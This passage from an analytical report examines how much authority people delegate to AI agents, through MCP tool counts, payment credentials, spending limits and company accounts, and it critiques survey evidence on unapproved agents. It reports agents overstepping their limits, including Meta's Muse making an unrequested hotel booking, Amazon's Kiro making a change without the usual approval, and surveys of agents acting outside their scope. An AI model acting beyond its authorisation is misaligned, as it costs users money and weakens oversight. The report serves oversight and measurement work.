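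Software and IT account for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads, while business, finance and customer service account for 18 per cent of the tools and 5 per cent of downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance has more action tools than would be predicted from its stakes, so Stein counted payment tools separately. That prediction is loose, however, because an occupation's stakes explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in how many action tools it has.

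The share of new servers built with AI help rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. Stein looked for traces in each project's first month, such as a line crediting Claude Code as co-author or a settings file for an AI coding product. This method misses many projects built with AI help. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged that AI had written the README in 85, but only 24 of those had traces of a coding agent. Some of the rise may also come from developers moving from chatbots, which leave no trace in a project's history, to coding agents that automatically add a credit. Helping to write a server also doesn't give an agent access to anything, because somebody still has to install the server and connect it to an account.

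### From downloads to authority

The 65 per cent is a share of downloads, although Stein's abstract calls it a share of "total usage" and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, repeats that description. A download occurs when a computer fetches a server's code from a registry, which may happen again whenever a developer sets up a fresh virtual machine. A company that runs coding agents on thousands of short-lived machines could add thousands of downloads without giving any agent a new permission, while someone who installs a server once and uses it daily for a year may add only one. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

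Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers have download data. The figures leave out servers that run remotely, the ready-made connectors in apps such as Claude, and everything companies build for themselves. Smithery records some remote use, and IT tools made up about 80 per cent of it in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 90 per cent of registry downloads. This suggests that the download data are biased towards developers, though not enormously. Location data are even more limited. About half of the PyPI downloads came from the United States, but an internet address can belong to a data centre far from the person using the agent.

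An agent with an action tool installed may still lack permission to use it. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, offers an MCP server with tools that make changes, but the server rejects calls to those tools from users with read-only access. Administrators can also switch the tools off for a whole organisation.

An agent's autonomy also depends on the application that connects it to a tool. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers and found that only 37.2 per cent required someone to approve a tool call before it ran. Among them, NextChat sends the model's request straight to the tool and logs it, while ChatMCP shows a box in which the user must allow or cancel the call. The same calendar server would therefore give an agent more autonomy in NextChat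 than in ChatMCP, but its download figures would be identical. The 37.2 per cent is a share of applications, not users, so a project with ten stars counts as much as a popular one.

### One install, every tool

The registries count downloads of servers, not of individual tools. To estimate how often each tool was used, Stein assumed that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it.

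Suppose people install a search server 300 times and a notes server 100 times in one month. The search server has two perception tools, and the notes server has two tools for reading and eight for editing. Agents make ten searches for each install of the search server, and they read nine notes and edit one for each install of the notes server.

| What is counted | Perception only | Action | Action share |
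|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, under Stein's assumption | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| Calls that agents make | 3,900 | 100 | 2.5% |
| Installs, by whether the server has an action tool | 300 | 100 | 25% |

Suppose the people using the notes server switch to a rival that does the same job with 16 smaller editing tools, such as one for titles and another for tags. Stein's method would now put the action share at 67 per cent, although the agents' abilities and behaviour haven't changed. The method can also err in the other direction, because a server with a single tool for running shell commands adds only one action tool per install, even though that tool can do more than all 16 editing tools together.

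The assumption works better for measuring agents' authority than their use of tools. Installing the notes server gives the agent access to all eight editing tools, whether or not it ever calls them. But the share of installs that include any action tool would measure authority better, because it doesn't depend on how many tools a developer splits the work into. Of the published servers in the study, 58 per cent include at least one action tool.

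Thirteen servers account for 79 per cent of the NPM downloads, so such distortions may not cancel out, even with thousands of servers. The number of tools on a few popular servers, and the labels Claude gave those tools, could account for much of the rise from 27 to 65 per cent.

### How reliable the labels are

Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. Their labels for perception, reasoning and action matched Claude's 81 per cent of the time. They also agreed fairly well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

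The division into narrow and general is much less reliable. Six of the raters checked it and agreed with Claude 72 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.3. Since only about a fifth of published servers were general, a rater who called every server narrow would have agreed with Claude nearly 80 per cent of the time. The rise from 41 to 50 per cent depends on this label, but it may still be real, because a few servers dominate the downloads and a program that controls a whole browser is hard to mistake for a narrow tool.

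Agreement on the broad area of work was also weak for servers, with a kappa of 0.32, and assignments to specific tasks were even less reliable. Stein therefore reports mainly the broadest categories. The stakes scores need the finer assignments because each score is linked to an occupation through a single task. However, Stein found that grouping the results into broad occupational clusters was about as reliable as using the 12 areas.

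### Browsers and shells

A tool for sending cryptocurrency has one use, but an agent can use a mouse-clicking tool to send cryptocurrency, edit an encyclopedia or file a tax return, and the tool's description doesn't show which. Descriptions of shell tools are just as uninformative, because what a shell tool can access depends on the user's account, which the developer who published the tool knows nothing about.

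General-purpose tools probably already affect the finding that software dominates. They made up about 45 per cent of downloads over the whole period, and only about 10 per cent of all downloads fell outside IT, so at least three-quarters of general-purpose downloads must carry the IT label. For a browser controller, that label describes the technology rather than the job it is used for, so an agent that fills in insurance forms through a browser could be counted as doing IT work.

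The number of tools can fall even as an agent becomes able to do more. For example, a developer might replace 20 narrow tools with one that runs any command, which would lower the count by 19.

Stein expects tool counts to become less informative about particular industries if general tools keep spreading. One suggested remedy is to track "skills", written workflows that tell an agent how to use its tools for a specific job. A published skill for processing insurance claims, for example, would identify the industry. But a skill is a set of instructions and grants no access, so counting skills would measure agents' authority less directly than counting tools does. Stein also accepts that the method will stop working if agents start to write their own tools as they need them, because there would be no published tools to count.

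### Counts since March 2026

AISI's public dashboard of monthly installs covers the same 16 months as the study. Later counts by others are larger. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, August 2026) reports that the security company Island scanned 475,865 tools across 33,563 server builds for security problems. Island found that 36 per cent of the builds matched a rule that it prioritises for review, though a match does not confirm a vulnerability.

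In October, Tang and colleagues reported 1,328,233 tools, about 7.5 times Stein's total. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method, so the ratio is not a growth rate. They collected servers from 17 marketplaces, several of them Chinese, included projects with no stars, and extracted tools from source code instead of READMEs.

Many of the tools in the count do the same thing. The institute found 18 tools from different servers that all send email through Gmail. Another one would raise the count without letting agents do anything new. When the institute grouped the tools it could classify by what they do, 953,172 tools reduced to 58,915 distinct functions.

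Tang and colleagues classify only 15 per cent of tools as software development, against Stein's 67 per cent. Their scheme has 18 areas and lists infrastructure, data, the web and AI separately, whereas Stein's has 12 and groups the design and maintenance of IT systems into one. The two results could describe much the same tools, but they suggest that software's dominance among published tools depends heavily on how broadly researchers define software. Tang and colleagues' data can't extend Stein's series because they sorted tools by function, not into perception, reasoning and action.

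Stein developed the tool monitor as part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England, and tested it on payment tools with the UK's financial authorities. Stein recommends it for early scanning, to help regulators decide which firms to interview and what usage data to request. In April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability confirmed in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was still working with AISI on the risks that AI agents might pose to financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had also asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

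Three months later, Breeden (2026) said in the speech *Agents of change* that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents to recommend purchases, and that people still carried out the transactions. By then, developers had spent more than a year publishing tools that let agents make payments. This is a reason not to assume that agents already use the authority that published tools could give them.

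## Payment credentials and spending limits

An agent with a payment tool also needs a payment credential, which its user can supply as a card, a limited token, a signed permission or a cryptocurrency wallet. Most of these have a monetary limit, so payments are one of the few areas where delegated authority has an obvious unit of measurement.

### How an agent gets the means to pay

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with a stored card. The user gives the agent a card number, and the agent fills in a shop's checkout page as a person would. It can spend up to the card's limit unless its software pauses for the user's approval. The bank sees an ordinary online purchase, so its records may not show that an agent made it.

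A limited-use token replaces the card number with a credential that works only under certain conditions. The payments company Stripe offers these tokens through Link, its consumer wallet. In an example from Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, an agent is buying a $35 book. It sends Link a "spend request" with the price, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters. If the customer approves within 30 minutes, Link issues a single-use card number, which the agent enters at the checkout. If shipping pushes the price above $35, the agent has to send a new request.

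Link requires a passkey, fingerprint or face scan for each approval and does not accept passwords, so that only a person can approve. But the customer approves only the amount, and is responsible if the agent buys the wrong shirt within that amount. The customer also relies on a description written by the agent. Anthropic withholds this kind of text from Claude Code's classifier in case it is too persuasive.

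A signed mandate records what the agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, introduced two main kinds of mandate. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and price. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $150 each. The agent can then buy the tickets without asking the buyer again, and the seller can check the buyer's digital signature. AP2 works with several payment methods, so it does not itself determine whether a buyer can reverse a payment.

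With a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent can send money directly, without a bank that could reverse the payment. Coinbase's x402 protocol, launched in 2025, uses this method for small automatic purchases, such as buying data. The agent requests a file, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to a currency such as the dollar), and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and sends the file.

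Any spending limit has to come from the wallet, and wallets limit spending in different ways. Circle's *Custom policies* requires an owner who sets limits to set one each per transaction, day, week and month. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a cap on spending in any 24-hour period, above which the owner must approve the payment. FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)* covers x402 payments and resets on the first of each month, so an agent with a $500 limit could spend $500 on the last day of one month and another $500 the next day. Setting FluxaPay's limit to 0 removes it, even if the owner meant to stop all spending.

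### Who controls each scheme

The card networks have added agents to systems they already run. Visa registers agents, checks their digital signatures before releasing a credential, and ties each token to one agent. According to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card*, cardholders can set spending limits, choose merchant categories and require real-time approval for certain transactions. Mastercard also uses tokens in its equivalent, Agent Pay, and keeps a record of what the cardholder authorised.

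OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. After the buyer confirms an order, ChatGPT passes the seller a token that works only for that seller and only up to the amount of the order.

| Scheme | Who sets the limit | Does a person approve each purchase? | Can the buyer get the money back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Cardholder, within the card's own limit | If the cardholder requires it | Refund or card dispute |
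| Mastercard Agent Pay | Cardholder, within the card's own limit | Depends on what the cardholder authorised | Refund or card dispute |
| Google's AP2 | Buyer, in the mandate | Yes with a cart mandate, no with an intent mandate | Depends on the payment method |
| OpenAI and Stripe's ACP | Buyer, by confirming the order | Yes, as launched in 2025 | Refund or card dispute |
| Stripe's Link wallet | Stripe, plus the amount the buyer approves | Yes, according to Link's help page | Refund, or a complaint to Link |
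| x402 | Whoever sets up the wallet | Only if the wallet asks | Only if the seller agrees |

The row for Link may already be out of date. When Stripe launched the agent wallet in April 2026, a person had to review every request, but Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced plans to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act alone. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* now advertises that people can approve each amount or approve a budget for the agent to spend on its own, which conflicts with the help page. Visa's *Rise of agentic commerce* (2025) predicted a similar progression, from payments with active confirmation to low-risk payments that agents make on their own "within tight controls".

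The schemes also overlap, so adding their figures would count some purchases twice. The sample one-time card in Stripe's documentation is a Visa card, and a purchase with it could appear in both companies' totals. Yang reports in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe has taken a leading position in how shopping agents pay. A card network's count of agent purchases may therefore depend on whether it can recognise the agent behind a Stripe-issued card.

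### Public servers that can make payments

*How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein's study of MCP tools, reports that the number of public servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This is about a 34-fold increase, but the number of published tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period. The rise is therefore probably due more to the spread of MCP than to a particular interest in payments. By February 2026, payment servers made up about 8 per cent of the servers in the study.

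Claude rated each server from 0 to 4. A server at level 1 can only show information, such as past payments, and one at level 2 can create a payment request or link. A level 3 server pays through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and a level 4 server pays directly, for example on a blockchain. This scale, which Stein calls a scale of payment autonomy, mostly measures privileges. A level 3 server might make payments without anyone's approval, while a level 4 server might use a wallet that requires the owner to approve each one.

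Six human raters agreed with Claude's ratings 83 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, which is moderate agreement. It is also unclear which servers are included in the count of 1,578. Stein describes servers that can execute payments, but the chart's caption describes servers with "any tools for payments", which could include some that only display a balance.

The count also leaves out general-purpose tools. In the instructions to Claude, Stein gives a rating of 0 to Desktop Commander, even though it can run any command on a computer and an agent could use it to buy something with a stored card.

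As with calendar tools, unofficial payment servers can appear before official ones. An unofficial Coinbase wallet server was published on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Stein also found a trend towards tools for direct cryptocurrency payments, which concern financial regulators because there are fewer ways to reverse a transaction.

### What the companies report

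The payment networks' largest figures are for cards that could work with agents. The 5.2 billion credentials in PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) are Visa's total for every purpose, not the number that people have given to agents. The article also reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected that number to double in the coming months.

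Mastercard's chief executive said in April 2026 that nearly all Mastercards worldwide were enabled for Agent Pay, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Sees Agentic Commerce Growth Despite Travel Headwinds*. An agent has no authority to use an enabled card until the cardholder connects the card to it. Mastercard (2026) had announced New Zealand's first authenticated agent transactions only that February. In July, Mastercard's *Earnings review Q2 2026* (2026) described live agent transactions around the world and more than 30 partners for a service that handles payments between machines. Partners can have very different numbers of customers, so the number of partners is a poor measure of how many times agents have been granted authority to pay.

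The most informative figures come from Meta, which launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people had set it up within about six weeks and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

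These figures do not show how many agents can pay, because people can set up Muse without connecting a wallet. Calculating total spending would also require the number of purchases. The total would be $200 million if one user in ten had made a single $200 purchase, but $20 million if one in a hundred had. A few expensive trips could also raise the average well above what most people spend.

Zuckerberg also said that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because volumes were higher than expected. Neither the amount nor the kind of limit is public. Raising individual users' limits would have let their agents spend more, whereas raising a limit on Muse purchases as a whole may only have made room for purchases that people were already approving. According to Link's help page, a user's limit depends partly on past purchases and on the agent, and cannot be increased.

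Sarah Breeden observed in July that people still carried out the transactions. That is now partly out of date, because Muse can go through the checkout itself, but Stripe says consumers still have to approve the total of every purchase in the chat.

Payment approval does not cover every action that can cost money. In November, PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reported that Meta employees had complained about Muse taking actions they had not requested. A hotel booking may require no payment when it is made but carry a cancellation fee, so neither the approval screen nor the spending limit would necessarily stop it.

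### One million agents with $200 a week

If one million people each give an agent a credential with a limit of $200 a week, together they authorise up to $200 million of spending a week. If the agents spend $6 million in a week, they use 3 per cent of the authorised amount.

Transaction volume would not reflect most changes in that authority. If everyone doubled the limit to $400 but bought the same things, the volume would stay at $6 million while the authorised amount rose to $400 million. Authority also depends on approval requirements. If 900,000 of the credentials require a person to approve every purchase, the agents can spend only $20 million a week by themselves at the original $200 limit.

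| Situation | Total weekly limits | Agents can spend without approval | Agents actually spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential requires approval | $200 million | $200 million | $6 million |
| 900,000 credentials require approval | $200 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| No credential requires approval and limits double | $400 million | $400 million | $6 million |

The total limit of $200 million a week greatly overstates the likely loss, because all one million agents would have to fail in the same week to lose that much. If no credential required approval, and thieves took over one agent in a thousand and spent each one's full $200, they would take $200,000, or 0.1 per cent of the total limit. Banks would block some of the payments, and buyers would recover some of the money through disputes, although a successful dispute often moves the loss to the seller instead of eliminating it.

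Spending limits are a more useful measure when many agents could fail at once. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model would spread to every agent built on it. If a bad update made 10 per cent of the agents spend their full limits, they would spend $20 million, more than three times what all the agents normally spend in a week. Someone who looked only at past spending would expect those agents to spend about $600,000.

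Adding up spending limits can also misstate how much money is at risk. Link lets a customer connect several agents, and if two agents each have a $200 limit but share an account holding $250, they cannot spend $400 between them. An agent limited to $200 a day and $1,000 a month can spend at most $1,000 in a week, not the $1,400 its daily limit would allow. A weekly limit caps only one week's losses, so a fault that nobody notices for a month could cost four times the limit.

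### The most useful indicators

| Indicator | What it would measure | Closest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials outstanding | How many agents can pay | More than 10 million Muse set-ups, including any without a wallet |
| Total limits | The most agents could spend in a given period | Apparently none |
| Share of purchases without approval | How much buying no person checks | Product rules, but apparently no totals |
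| Disputes | How often buyers contest agents' purchases | Apparently none for agents alone |

The total that agents can spend without approval would probably be the best single measure, because it combines privileges with autonomy. At least some of the data exist. Stripe's software shows an agent its customer's limit, the amount used and the amount remaining for each transaction, day and 30-day period. Stripe could add up these figures and publish the totals without revealing anyone's purchases. It would need a rule for customers whose limit the software lists as unlimited, perhaps using the underlying card's limit instead.

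Stein suggests that financial regulators also track agents' share of all transactions, whether their payments cluster in particular markets or periods, and whether agents tend to act at the same time. These measures would be more useful for detecting threats to financial stability, such as many agents withdrawing deposits at once, than for measuring how much authority people have given agents.

Dispute rates are harder to interpret. Link sends complaints about unauthorised charges to its own support team, complaints about damaged goods to the seller, and complaints about an agent choosing the wrong product to the agent's developer, so no single company would necessarily see them all. A low rate of payment disputes could mean that agents buy the right things, or that customers report wrong purchases to someone else. For x402 payments, the rate could be zero because the protocol has no dispute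 process.

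## Company accounts held by agents, and agents used without approval

An agent that works inside a company needs accounts on the company's systems. An account is limited only by a list of permissions, whereas a payment credential usually has a dollar limit. Many companies do not know which agents hold which accounts. Security companies have funded much of the research on this, so it matters who asked the questions and how they worded them.

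### Four ways into a company's systems

Suppose a company wants an agent to write a weekly report from its customer database. The safest option is usually for an administrator to give the agent its own account, which can read sales records but change nothing. The database's log then records the agent's actions under its own name, and if something goes wrong, the administrator can disable the account without affecting anyone else.

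Letting an agent share an existing service account takes less work than creating a new one. A service account is a login for software rather than a person, and the company may already have one that runs its billing program and nightly backups. An agent that signs in with it gets every permission those programs need. Logs record the agent and the other programs under the same name, and disabling the account to stop the agent would also stop billing and backups.

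An employee can also let the agent use their own account. When the employee clicks "Allow" on a sign-in screen, the database issues a token, a credential that lets the agent act for the employee without knowing the password. The usual standard for this is OAuth. The token may cover everything the employee can do, or only part of it if the screen offers that choice.

A developer might instead paste a long-lived key into the agent's settings. The key works like a password until someone revokes it, which may be years later. It can give access to any kind of account, so an agent with a carefully restricted account of its own can still have a poorly protected key.

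Baron (2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that promotes computer security. Baron asked them how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, and let them choose several answers. The most common answer was an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a piece of software), at 52 per cent, followed by a shared or generic service account at 43 per cent, a dedicated identity for the agent at 36 per cent and a human user's identity at 31 per cent. The 43 per cent is therefore the share of organisations that put at least some agents on shared accounts, and the share of agents on such accounts could be much lower.

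Baron also asked what typically determines an agent's access, and the answers add up to roughly 100 per cent. Only 11 per cent chose a shared account, while 23 per cent chose the permissions of the person making the request and 18 per cent chose the agent's own permissions. Shared accounts seem to be widespread but not usually the main arrangement.

Another survey report, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), describes "widespread reliance on static credentials", such as long-lived keys. Among Baron's respondents, 9 per cent said their organisations rarely or never replaced agents' credentials, and 33 per cent didn't know how often they were replaced. The problem is older than AI agents. According to Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), more than 45 per cent of organisations had access keys they had not replaced for at least six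 months.

### What an agent inherits from an employee

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* gives the example of a sales operations manager with eight permissions in a customer database. She can view, edit, delete and export sales opportunities, share them with outsiders, reassign territories, and create or delete reports. Over 90 days she views 15 of the 500 opportunities and edits three, so she uses two of her eight permissions.

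If she lends her full login to an agent so that it can update closing dates, the agent gets all eight, including the six she never uses and so may not have thought about. A list of the company's accounts would look the same, although the agent can now delete every opportunity in the database.

Amazon had a disputed case of this kind in December 2025, when a cost-tracking service failed in one of its cloud regions. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* says that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes. But Amazon reportedly treated Kiro as an extension of an engineer with broad permissions, so it could make the change without approval. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said they could have caused the same problem with any developer tool. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's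 *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* said the engineer had a role "with broader permissions than expected".

The two sides disagree about whether to blame the agent, but both accounts involve a person with excessive permissions. Amazon is right that the engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, but its statement doesn't show whether the engineer would have. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

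Attackers can also exploit a delegated login. *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel traced a breach to a small AI tool after attackers had compromised the tool's connection to Google Workspace. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that a Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All". The attacker could then use the stolen token without a password or a second login check. Such connections often stay active long after an employee sets them up, and security teams rarely see them.

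### How many permissions go unused

Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, and the data-security company Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. They found that 96 per cent went unused over 90 days.

Many of the unused permissions belong to people who never open the application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers do anything over 90 days. Those active workers use 17 per cent of their permissions. If all workers held equal numbers of permissions, overall use would be 0.7 per cent, not the 4 per cent implied by the title. The figures can still be consistent if active workers hold more permissions than others, or if a few busy applications raise the total.

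The 17 per cent figure is probably the better guide to the access an agent inherits when an employee connects it to one application, since people have little reason to connect an agent to one they never open. The 96 per cent figure is more relevant to a company-wide assistant that receives all of an employee's access at once.

Oso counts a permission as an action on a type of record, so a worker who can read 1,000 documents and reads one counts as having fully used that permission. Workers opened 9 per cent of the individual sensitive records they could reach. A 90-day window also makes some necessary access look excessive. For example, an accountant who closes the books every December will appear not to need permission to do so in a study that ends in June.

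Oso writes that, to its knowledge, nobody had studied this before. But Microsoft's 2023 report, based on more than 500 risk assessments, had already found that accounts on cloud computing systems used only 1 per cent of their permissions. The two studies cover different kinds of system, so they don't show a trend.

Neither study measures what agents inherit. Oso says most companies let agents inherit human permissions by default, but only 31 per cent of Baron's respondents said that agents operated under a person's identity. Oso and Cyera also argue that agents will use permissions that people leave unused. Oso describes its comparison, in which an agent reaches every available record within seconds, as illustrative. Microsoft's data give some reason to doubt the argument, because software accounts used less than 5 per cent of their permissions. An agent that chooses its own steps may well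 use more than ordinary software, which repeats fixed routines, but confirming this would require logs of what agents do with inherited accounts.

### What the surveys asked

Baron's survey is one of several that security companies have commissioned. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for another Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey and helped write its questions. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) presents the results. Cequence Security commissioned a third survey from the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), covering organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 91 per cent of EMA's respondents worked in technology functions and 71 per cent worked for organisations based in North America.

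| Sponsor | Respondents | Headline | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 43% use shared accounts | A shared account is one of the ways their agents sign in |
| Aembit | Same | 68% cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's | Anything short of being able to tell "very clearly" |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | 53% have had agents exceed their permissions | It happens "occasionally or sometimes" |
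| Cequence | 202 IT and security decision-makers, report published August 2026 | 94% are confident that agents do not have too much access | They are "very or somewhat confident" |
| Cequence | Same | 33% enforce least privilege | New agents get only the access their task requires |

The 68 per cent figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it would include respondents who could usually, but not always, tell an agent from a person. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them, although most of those only "somewhat" agreed. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), also states that 85 per cent of organisations use agents in production, but 18 per cent of respondents said they used no agents at all, so the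 true figure can be at most 82 per cent.

To illustrate what Zenity's survey means by an agent exceeding its permissions, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to suggest suppliers but emails one to request a quote. The agent must already have been able to send email, so "exceeding its permissions" here means doing more than someone intended. Eight per cent of respondents said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", a figure that seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including those who answered "occasionally".

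Together, EMA's two main figures mean that at least 61 per cent of respondents were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but didn't say that new agents got only the access they needed. These answers can be consistent, because someone who is "somewhat confident" may expect a later review to remove any excess access, and 38 per cent said their organisations gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically. Still, the overlap suggests that respondents' confidence was often based on something other than a check of each agent's permissions.

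EMA also found that 65 per cent of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. Across all organisations surveyed, 29 per cent reported a measurable impact and 36 per cent caught the problem before it had one. However, 46 per cent couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days, so many respondents would have had trouble checking their answers, and some who reported no incidents may have missed them.

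The surveys also conflict about shared accounts. In EMA's survey, only 3 per cent said agents shared or inherited credentials, and 54.5 per cent said they enforced a unique identity for every agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Baron's figures were 43 per cent for shared accounts and 31 per cent for human identities. EMA surveyed only larger organisations, but differences in the questions probably explain more of the gap. Another 32 per cent of EMA's respondents said they required unique identities but did not enforce the rule, and such firms could have told Baron that they used shared accounts. A different EMA survey, cited by the identity company Ory, found that 60.5 per cent managed agents with a mixture of human and service accounts.

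### Who benefits from the findings

Each sponsor sells something that addresses the problem its survey found. Aembit sells identity management for agents, and the survey it paid for found gaps in identity management. Cequence sells a gateway that checks what agents do. In the post *Agents Without Guardrails*, Cequence's head of marketing cites EMA's results as evidence that identity is necessary but "isn't sufficient", and ends by offering the gateway (Dasher, 2026). Zenity tells security managers that its report will help them argue for "dedicated AI agent security investment".

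The results could still be accurate. CSA's own analysts handled the data in its surveys, and security companies often know where their customers struggle. But the sponsors helped write CSA's questions, and a sponsor has little reason to ask a question that might show that its product is unnecessary. Answers are especially easy to steer when a question asks whether people agree with a statement. For example, 74 per cent of Baron's respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, but 53 per cent only "somewhat" agreed, and respondents could agree without knowing about any particular agent.

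News reports can distort the findings further. The headline of Alger (2026), *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, applies to agents a figure that describes organisations, although one organisation may have five agents and another 5,000. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* applies Baron's figure for organisations to workers.

Oso and Cyera have the same commercial interest. In *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, Oso's chief executive recalls betting colleagues before the study that users had far more access than they used. Oso and Cyera's evidence is still stronger than that of the surveys, because they counted recorded actions instead of collecting opinions. Another analyst with the same logs could repeat the count, change the 90-day window or separate active employees from inactive ones. However, the logs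 come from companies that had already bought security tools, and Oso says these companies take security seriously.

### Three ways to count unapproved use

An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot may leak confidential information, but the chatbot can't change anything in the company's systems, whereas an unapproved agent with the employee's login can. Figures for "shadow AI", a common name for unapproved AI use, often combine chatbots and agents.

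Employee surveys can reveal use that the company doesn't know about. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), the research firm Apprize360 asked 492 office workers in seven countries whether they had ever used an AI tool for work "WITHOUT explicit approval" from their IT or security team. Fifty-two per cent said yes, and 24 per cent said they did so regularly. All respondents had worked with AI in the previous three months, so the share of all employees is presumably lower. The question also covers people whose employers have no rule about using AI tools. Other respondents may have hidden use that their employer forbids, which would make the figure too low.

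Okta's question covered chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents. Okta found that 16 per cent of workers had shared login details or passwords with an AI tool, rising to more than 20 per cent among those who used unapproved tools. An agent could use these credentials to act, but pasting a password into a chatbot doesn't give the chatbot a working connection to the account.

Companies can use network and device logs to identify particular agents. OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent that people install themselves. It can read email, open files, control a browser and run shell commands, and its owner can direct it through WhatsApp or Slack. A company can look for OpenClaw by searching company computers for the folders it creates, or by checking which outside programs hold tokens for the company's email and messaging accounts.

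Token Security (2026), which sells software for controlling agents' access, found in less than a week of analysis that 22 per cent of its customers had employees actively using OpenClaw. It published this finding in January 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*). The percentage is of companies, so a firm where two people out of 10,000 use OpenClaw counts as much as one where half the staff do. Bitdefender, another security company, found employees installing "hundreds of AI agents" on corporate machines, but that number means little unless we know how many machines Bitdefender monitors.

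Device logs can miss many OpenClaw installations because employees may run the agent at home. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* notes that personal devices often store access to work email and internal tools. Token Security describes an employee who runs the agent on a personal laptop, connects it to the company's Slack and controls it through WhatsApp. A scan of work computers would not find the agent, but Slack's list of connected programs might show its access token.

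Vanta, whose analysis the Cloud Security Alliance published, finds unapproved software by connecting to the systems employees use to log in to work applications. These sign-in records can miss services that people join with a personal email address. Of Okta's respondents who used unapproved tools, 80 per cent said it was easier to use their own accounts.

Surveys of firms can miss agents that managers have not found. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, funded by Token Security, found that 82 per cent of organisations had unknown agents. In Zenity's survey, 54 per cent reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to give much idea of how many each firm had. Firms with better detection can also look worse, because their managers find more agents to report.

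| Figure | What it counts | Chatbots or agents? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, from Okta | Workers who have used an unapproved AI tool | Both | Everyone surveyed already used AI |
| 22%, from Token Security | Customer companies where employees use OpenClaw | Agents | A few users are enough to count |
| 54%, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations reporting 1–100 unsanctioned agents | Agents | Misses agents nobody has found |
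| 82%, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations that had unknown agents | Agents | More searching produces a higher figure |

Of the four figures, Token Security's 22 per cent is the best measure of unapproved agents with real access, because it comes from records and concerns a program that can act. But it dates from January and covers only one agent. None of the four gives the share of employees who have connected an unapproved agent to a work account, which would be more useful.

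### OpenClaw on work machines

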